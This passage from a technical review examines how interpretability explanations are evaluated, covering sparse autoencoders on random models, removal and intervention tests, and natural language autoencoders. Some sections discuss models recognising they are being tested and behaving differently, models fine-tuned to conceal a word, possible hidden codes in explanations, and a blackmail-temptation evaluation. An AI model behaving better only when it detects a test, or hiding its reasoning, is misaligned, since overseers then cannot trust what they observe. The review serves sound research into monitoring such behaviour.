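The directions have changed, but the list $z$ is the same, so an SAE trained on $x'$ may be able to recover $z$. A latent labelled "the word 'small'" could then describe the network's activations correctly. The noise control supports this interpretation, because scores fell sharply when each word no longer had a consistent vector.

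Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might be interpreting random networks faithfully in this limited sense. They also consider whether a random network could create sparse structure of its own. When they passed either structured data or pure noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost equally sparsely. They leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

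This reply defends the labels but weakens the inference people draw from them. A high score does not show that training put the concept there or that the model uses it, and both claims matter to someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer. A good label can belong to a latent that reflects no learned computation, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2.

The scores do sometimes differ between trained and random models. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores, though the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which autointerpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork depends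 on several pieces at once, so an SAE would find less in a network that merely preserves its input. A good score may therefore mean less when more of the labels could have come straight from the input.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In a frozen-decoder SAE, each latent has a fixed, random decoder direction, and training adjusts only the encoder. In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a soft-frozen SAE, training can move each decoder direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

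The researchers compared these with fully trained SAEs on three kinds of test. The interpretability score was the accuracy on a detection test with equal numbers of texts that did and didn't activate the latent. Probing tests whether a single latent alone can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that the model still gives French as the language spoken there.

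In the headline figures, partly random SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single partly random SAE achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen version, and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder version. The table gives the results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

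| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across this layer and two others, one of them in a different model, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is therefore too strong to describe all the results.

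The interpretability result is simple to explain, because an autointerpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder removes little of what the score measures, since the encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The decoder result is still a useful warning about steering, which uses the decoder direction, because a good label is almost no evidence of whether that direction is the model's own.

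The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature of the model would almost certainly be out of reach of every latent, but a latent could still turn a long way towards it. If the feature is at right angles to the starting direction, a turn of 37 degrees gives a cosine similarity of 0.6, whereas two random directions in an activation space of this size would almost never exceed 0.1. The researchers also tested a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only about 18 degrees, and most of the performance remained. Causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

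On the other two layers, the causal editing scores seem to carry very little information. Nearly all of them were between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE failed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart.

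Korznikov and colleagues respond to the objection that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of latents. When they allowed five latents per concept, the fully trained SAE in the table scored 0.85 on probing and the best partly random one scored 0.80. They consider this gap marginal and add that people label and steer latents one at a time. But the gap is wider than it was with a single latent, which gives the objection some support.

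### Whether better labels mean better steering

Autointerpretability scores might help to find latents that are good for controlling a model, even if they do not show that the model learned a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average interpretability score and a steering score, for which a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

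The two scores were weakly related, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30. In about 65% of pairs of these SAEs, the one with the better labels was also better for steering. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It disappeared or turned slightly negative when several hundred latents were active. The figures for each sparsity level are uncertain because each is based on only 15 SAEs.

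To find latents that steer well, the researchers then amplified each one and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. On Gemma-2-2B, choosing latents this way raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2. This criterion uses only the latent's effect on the output, not its label.

Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and usefulness then disappears (tau = −0.07). This tau relates an SAE's interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved its steering score, not to the score it reached. An SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show that well-labelled latents are bad for steering. The earlier figure of 0.30 is a better guide. It suggests that a label which predicts when a latent is active is a poor substitute for testing what the latent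 does.

### Scores that use human annotations

People have already annotated images with many of the concepts that an SAE might find in an image model. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds with annotated colours and markings, and of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each concept, they searched for up to three latents whose activity best matched the annotations across all the images. The match score is the average F1 score of these pairings.

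A latent could match "spotted breast" only because spotted birds tend to appear against a certain background. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted. Their perturbation score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. Activity counts as 1 or 0. If the "spotted" latents always turned on and the "solid" latents always turned off, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2.

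They then compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The match score fell clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score dropped to nearly zero. Three existing metrics were worse at telling them apart. The first measures the similarity of the images that activate a latent, and it barely changed. The second measures how well individual latents predict an attribute. It separated trained from untrained SAEs on the everyday scenes but not on the birds. The third measures whether images that are close together in the model's activations stay close together in the SAE, and it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The first two metrics were designed for single latents, so averaging them over a whole SAE may not be a fair test.

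The match score passed this check but did not reliably predict the perturbation score. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matches generally improved as the dictionary grew, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries contain more latents that happen to correlate with an annotation.

Both scores also depend on which concepts people chose to annotate. If a model relied on a texture that no annotator had named, a latent that tracked it perfectly would get no credit for it. Because Klotz and colleagues randomised the SAE and not the image model, their check cannot show whether a model learned the concepts. A random image network might preserve enough colour and pattern for a trained SAE to score well on it, just as the random Pythia models preserved words.

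## Tests that check an explanation against the model

Klotz and colleagues' annotated photographs can show that a latent tracks spotted breasts, but not that the image model relies on it. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the output. They can remove the words an explanation highlights, intervene on the model's activations or weights, or check whether people who read the explanation get better at predicting the model's answers to other inputs. The results of these tests depend on the model, unlike the output of an edge detector. But they measure consequences of faithfulness, and an unfaithful explanation can sometimes have the same consequences.

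### Removing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. If a classifier gives its chosen class $j$ a probability of $m(x)_j$ on the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j ,$$

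where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that a model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should preserve it. Suppose that a classifier is 90% sure that a review is positive, 40% sure without the highlighted words and 85% sure with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency 0.05, which are both good results.

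Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can conflict. If "gorgeous" and "witty" are each enough for a positive verdict, highlighting only "gorgeous" scores very well on sufficiency and almost zero on comprehensiveness. Another removal test counts how many words a researcher must remove to change the model's decision. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that do best on that test can do worst on sufficiency.

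DeYoung and colleagues also scored random highlights as a baseline for each classifier. The table gives their results for film reviews, averaged over highlights covering 1% to 50% of each review.

| Highlights | Agreement with people's highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
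| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored lower than attention or the gradient for agreement with people, but it had the best removal scores. On articles about medical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement and random highlights scored 0.014, yet attention's comprehensiveness was no better than random (−0.002 against −0.001). The classifier for those articles was poor, so perhaps it didn't rely much on any particular words.

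Removing words can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's confidence may fall only because of that. This could be why attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 halved when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words instead of deleting them. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise the same objection to tests that delete concepts from image classifiers. Painting a region grey or setting an activation to zero may not erase a concept completely and may disturb other concepts. They also cite an attack that hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour on the unrealistic inputs that some explanation methods use.

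### Training on the alterations used in the test

The company Guide Labs proposed a remedy in August 2026, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its model Steerling-8B is trained to restore words hidden behind a mask marker, so when a researcher later masks a word to see whether it mattered, the input resembles what the model saw in training. The paper credits Madsen and colleagues with making masked inputs familiar in the same way in 2024, by fine-tuning existing models.

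Guide Labs sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Validity requires training to have covered the alterations in the test. Agreement requires the explanation to predict their effects, so that

$$\lvert \Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y \rvert \le \xi ,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's score for output $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is the permitted error.

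Masked training helps with validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. Steerling-8B's word-level explanations use integrated gradients over a series of mixtures between the mask's vector and the word's vector. Guide Labs describes these mixtures as familiar to the model, but masked training includes only the two ends of the series. A model that is good at restoring words may also infer a masked word from its neighbours, in which case its answer would barely change even if it had used the word when it was present. Fine-tuning an existing model for the test also changes it, so the results may not apply to the original.

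### Removing parts of the model in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues built a removal test into the training of their weight components. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors $U_c$ and $V_c$, plus a remainder $\Delta$. For every input, a second network estimates how necessary each piece is, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The test then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$:

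$$W'(m) = m_\Delta \Delta + \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top , \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1 .$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ has to stay. A piece with $g_c = 0$ can go entirely, partly or not at all, and so can the remainder. None of these choices should change the model's output much, so training penalises

$$D\big(f(x \mid W),\; f(x \mid W'(m))\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's output on input $x$ and $D$ is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Training uses some random values of $m$ and some that an adversary has chosen to do as much damage as possible.

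Removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would be easier, but some bad explanations would pass that test. Suppose that one piece raises a word's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone shows that the output depends on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a fake explanation that amounts to a lookup table. For each training text, someone makes up a piece that produces the right output by itself, and marks it as necessary only for that text. They add one more piece to make the total equal the real weights. This explanation uses a single piece per text and reproduces every output perfectly, but it could be written without looking inside the model. It fails a stricter test that leaves some of the other pieces in place, because they interfere with the output. The stricter test also lets researchers combine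 explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set for a second, the two sets together should work for both.

They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. At a single token, there are more than $10^{2900}$ ways to remove whole pieces from the rest. That is too many to test them all, so an adversary can only search for a combination whose removal damages the output. The longer it searched, the more the output changed.

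| Steps of the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The explanation therefore fails its own test against a persistent adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can do better, but argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects from pieces that hardly matter. They suggest protecting against the removals that people are likely to make in practice. This seems sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it makes the standard for faithfulness depend on the intended use. The explanation is also only approximate in ordinary conditions. With only the necessary pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training.

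### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Many researchers intervene on activations instead of weights. They might copy an activation from a prompt about a queen into a prompt about a king and see whether the model's next word changes from "he" to "she". If it does, they usually conclude that the activation carries gender in the model's normal computation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this inference by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

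$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a direction and $b$ is slightly higher than $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts and can only become active during an intervention. To label each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and checked whether the new answer disappeared. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

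Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction in the activations to swap to produce the desired answer. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On a task about subjects and verbs, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of pronoun cases, mostly through planted pathways.

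One safeguard is to check whether the altered activation looks like a normal one. On the pronoun task, this check did worse than guessing, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, because activations looked more normal when the change succeeded through the wrong pathway than when it succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suspect that a small change can be enough to flip the answer through a planted pathway, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

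Their own check looks at what happens later in the network. It repeats the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\Pi})\big)}{\text{median of } \lvert LD \rvert \text{ in normal runs}} .$$

$LD$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and $LD_\Pi$ is the same difference with the neurons held in range. The AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. In a harder version, the pathway acted through 128 neurons that each stayed in range, so only their combination was unusual. The AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing the whole pattern of activity with similar normal runs raised it to at least 0.73 in five of six cases,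 but in the sixth it was 0.48, no better than chance.

Tests with planted pathways can't show how common such pathways are in practice. In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions as suspicious, except with a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged about 30% of successes on subjects and verbs. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of wrong-pathway successes when the planted pathways kept every neuron in range. Penalising unusual later activity while training DAS may help. On GPT-2, it cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and the intervention still worked in 87% to 89% of cases.

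### When many explanations pass

An intervention can also work as intended without showing which explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

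Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might represent its intermediate steps. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". To test each algorithm, they changed a step and its matching neurons together, then compared the resulting outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of matching them to the neurons.

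As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so the problem might be less severe in language models. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one, and the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different mechanism.

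Bushnaq and colleagues think that deleting everything outside a circuit at once is too weak a test. A stricter test would require that any combination of parts outside the circuit can be removed without changing the answer, which would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits. It would not always leave only one explanation, because it could not distinguish between two pathways that are each enough to produce the answer. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having more than one explanation matters. People who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, but that isn't enough for people who want to know which mechanism the network used.

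### Predicting the model's answers

The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does not require access to the model's internals. In that study, published in February 2026, 18 language models answered questions with two possible answers and explained their choices. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, which differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five predictor models then guessed the answer to the second question. The score divides the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation by the largest gain possible:

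$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} .$$

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of questions. The average across models was 43% on diabetes but 6% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men, contrary to its explanation.

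Any sensible explanation might help the predictors, whether or not it described the model's reasoning, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outside model's explanation lacks. But the replacements still scored 28% to 33%, about nine tenths as much as the originals, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore seems not to require any information about what caused the answer.

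A false explanation is harder to detect when the test uses real records. Suppose a model decides on loans by postcode, but its explanation cites income. Postcode and income usually vary together in real records, so the false explanation would predict most decisions correctly. A rich applicant from a poor area would expose it, but such applicants are rare. A removal test could separate the two features, but it might create an applicant unlike any in the training data. The score is also an average, and the researchers warn that it may not be enough where a single failure is dangerous. They don't know how the score would change if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

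Predictive tests have another weakness when the explanation is a surrogate, a simple model that researchers train to copy a complex one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well a linear surrogate $g$ copies the outputs of a network $f$:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} .$$

This quantity is usually called fidelity. Like the prediction test, it concerns only outputs. The surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity of 0.92.

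| Model | Share of variation in real costs explained |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained to copy the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but none of its advantage over a linear model. Losing that advantage was unavoidable, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model on the same data, but the further drop to 0.67 is odd. If all three models had used the same data, a gap that large would mean that most of the network's error followed a simple linear pattern, which training should have removed. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

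In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 in both ordinary-income and highest-income districts. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the ordinary districts and more accurately in the richest ones, so its fidelity did not show which model to trust. A faithful explanation should reproduce a model's mistakes, so poor accuracy alone does not make a surrogate unfaithful. The problem with the insurance surrogate is that the 8% of the network's behaviour it missed included whatever made the network better than a linear model.

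### What each test can refute

| Test | What a failure counts against | How a wrong explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or keeping words | The model needed these words, or they were enough | The model reacts to the damaged text, or uses the words in a different way |
| Intervening inside the model | This part produces the behaviour | The intervention activates an unusual pathway, or several mechanisms fit equally well |
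| Predicting other answers | The model follows the stated rule on similar inputs | The explanation cites something that usually accompanies the real cause |

Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because a model may have a second reason for its answer or compensate for a disabled part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to claim only what their evidence supports. If disabling a circuit changes a model's behaviour, the result supports a claim about that intervention on those prompts, but it does not show that the circuit is the only mechanism or what the model would have done in an untested case.

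Researchers can check these tests by running them on explanations known to be wrong. Kumar and Ahuja did this for measures that try to rebuild an image classifier's output from a list of concepts and their importance. One existing measure gave a perfect score even when the importance values were random, because its calculation ignored them. Another measure trains a small network to rebuild the output. In one version, that network matched the classifier's top answer 9% of the time with the correct concepts and 98% of the time with random ones.

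Kumar and Ahuja's replacement multiplies each concept by its importance and sums the results, so it needs no training. With random importance values, it still matched the classifier's top answer 97.5% of the time, but its agreement with the classifier's ranking of all the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13. A test of the top answer alone would have missed most of the damage. The measure applies only to the classifier's last layer, because a sum of this kind can exactly reproduce that linear layer but not the nonlinear layers before it.

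## What happens when explanations of activations are trained

The small network that Kumar and Ahuja examined had learned to rebuild a classifier's answers even from random concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) similarly trains a network to rebuild a model's activations from an explanation, but it also trains the explanation, rewarding whatever text makes the rebuilding most accurate. Each explanation is a few short paragraphs of English, which a reader can easily take for an account of what the model was thinking.

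### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the language model they want to explain. The verbaliser is a full copy, prompted to describe a vector. The activation replaces one token's embedding in the prompt, and the verbaliser then generates text in the usual way. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, often about two thirds of the way through the model. It processes this text, and a simple learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

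Plain copies do not work, because the verbaliser has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a token's embedding, and it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would be using there to predict what comes next. Claude is given the text but not the activation. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. After this stage, the explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

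Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser $V$ writes descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$, the reconstructor $R$ turns each one back into a vector, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left[\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 \,\right],$$

with every activation scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser's output is a sample of words, so it learns by trial and error instead, with $-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$ as its reward. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The finished NLAs reach an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

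The loss rewards recovering the activation and contains no term for truth or readability. Suppose, as an invented example, that the activation is (1, 0). A true description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), and a false one leads it to (0.96, 0.28). The squared errors are 0.40 and 0.08, so training favours the false description. No person or model grades the text during this stage. Two things keep it readable: the initial training on Claude's summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from how the verbaliser wrote when that initial training ended. In early experiments without the initial training, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the explained variance kept rising.

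### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks where they already knew something the activation should contain. For three Claude models, the explanations became more useful on these tasks as training went on. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents this result as more important than the better reconstruction. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA. The researchers also note that a language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore be used to compare NLAs, but not to show that an NLA adds anything to reading the text.

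*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using pairs of texts that share a topic but differ in one fact, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answered a question about that fact, once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other text. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as likely as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred updates, it made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as likely. Part of the rise may come from the wrong explanations becoming more misleading, but the explanations clearly came to contain more than the topic.

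The verbaliser and reconstructor might also have learned to use a code hidden in the choice or order of words. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes lowered the explained variance only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the explained variance substantially, but those rewrites also remove information.

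NLAs can describe vectors that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's public NLAs on the word-vector puzzle in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen", using activations from four open models. The description of the resulting vector named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the description of the third word alone (here, "woman") never mentioned the target, the description of the combined vector did so 77% to 82% of the time. The paper also tested models fine-tuned to conceal a word. When an NLA described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, the description revealed the word for most of these models. A verbaliser that ignored its input and wrote something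 generally sensible could not have produced these results.

Explanations have also led to discoveries that other evidence then confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian, and the NLA's explanations had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

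The most important use of these explanations so far is to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it would in normal use. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in at least one explanation. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output.

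This measure moved in the expected direction in three tests. It was higher on evaluations than in normal use. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within noise. But the measure can miss awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, and even explanations of tokens right next to the open statement did not mention a test.

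In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some state inside the model distinguishes tests from normal use, but they do not think the manipulations show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or how benchmarks format their questions, would have changed in the same way.

### False claims and the use of repetition

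Writing quality fell steadily during training, which did not surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues because no part of the reward depended on it. Informal experiments suggest that some of the decline came from applying a logarithm to the reward, since removing it gave clearer text at the same explained variance.

False claims about the text were common from the start and stayed common. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA produced the false claim that the passage cited a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. Claims about a text's theme were true much more often than specific claims. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

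Results are worse for open models. Lek and colleagues had a judge model split explanations into single claims and check each against the text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. When the researchers repeated the training on three models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found the rate roughly flat. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between explained variance and an index that combines false claims with writing defects. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these high correlations are less impressive than they look. But their direction is enough to refute the hope that better reconstruction would eliminate false claims.

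That hope had some basis. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened more if the deleted claim was true than if it was false. Among false claims, deleting related ones worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Repetition was a better guide to which claims were true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, while an invented name or quotation can easily change from one token to the next. Consistency is therefore evidence here, although, as with SAEs, it would not reveal an error that recurs every time, such as always filling in the most famous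 king of a dynasty. The researchers also tested only claims about the text. It is unknown whether repetition is evidence for claims about the model's plans or beliefs, because there is no transcript of those to check against.

### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA is first trained on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so its final explanations could reflect those guesses more than the activations. In July 2026, two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing the guesses. They first ended every guess with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 of its roughly 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses, and by the end of training only 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned the city. A remark that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor,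 and it takes up space in an explanation of limited length.

In the main experiment, Claude had to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA from these descriptions and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in each NLA's explanations against the text, with partial credit.

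| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were false of the text (the researchers call such claims "implausible"). Someone who saw only the two explained variances could hardly have told which NLA was which. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds.

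The researchers offer two hypotheses, which could both be true. The first is that a few true details may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more to reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained only on that paragraph reached an explained variance of 0.67. The second hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If texts about dogs tend to produce one kind of falsehood and recipes another, the reconstructor can learn to infer the text from the falsehood.

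A quick follow-up makes the first hypothesis seem more likely. The verbaliser had to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It was bad at this, and the finished NLA wrote loose imitations of the text, often with the right gist and last word but the wrong details. Its explained variance was also 0.67.

These experiments used one small and rather old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for its version. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for larger models. But they do not seem to be an artifact of one judge model, since Lek and colleagues used a different one and found support for only 7.4% of the claims from Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The Opus 4.6 NLA also had a lower explained variance than the Qwen NLAs, about 0.61, which is another sign that explained variance is separate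 from the truth of the claims.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

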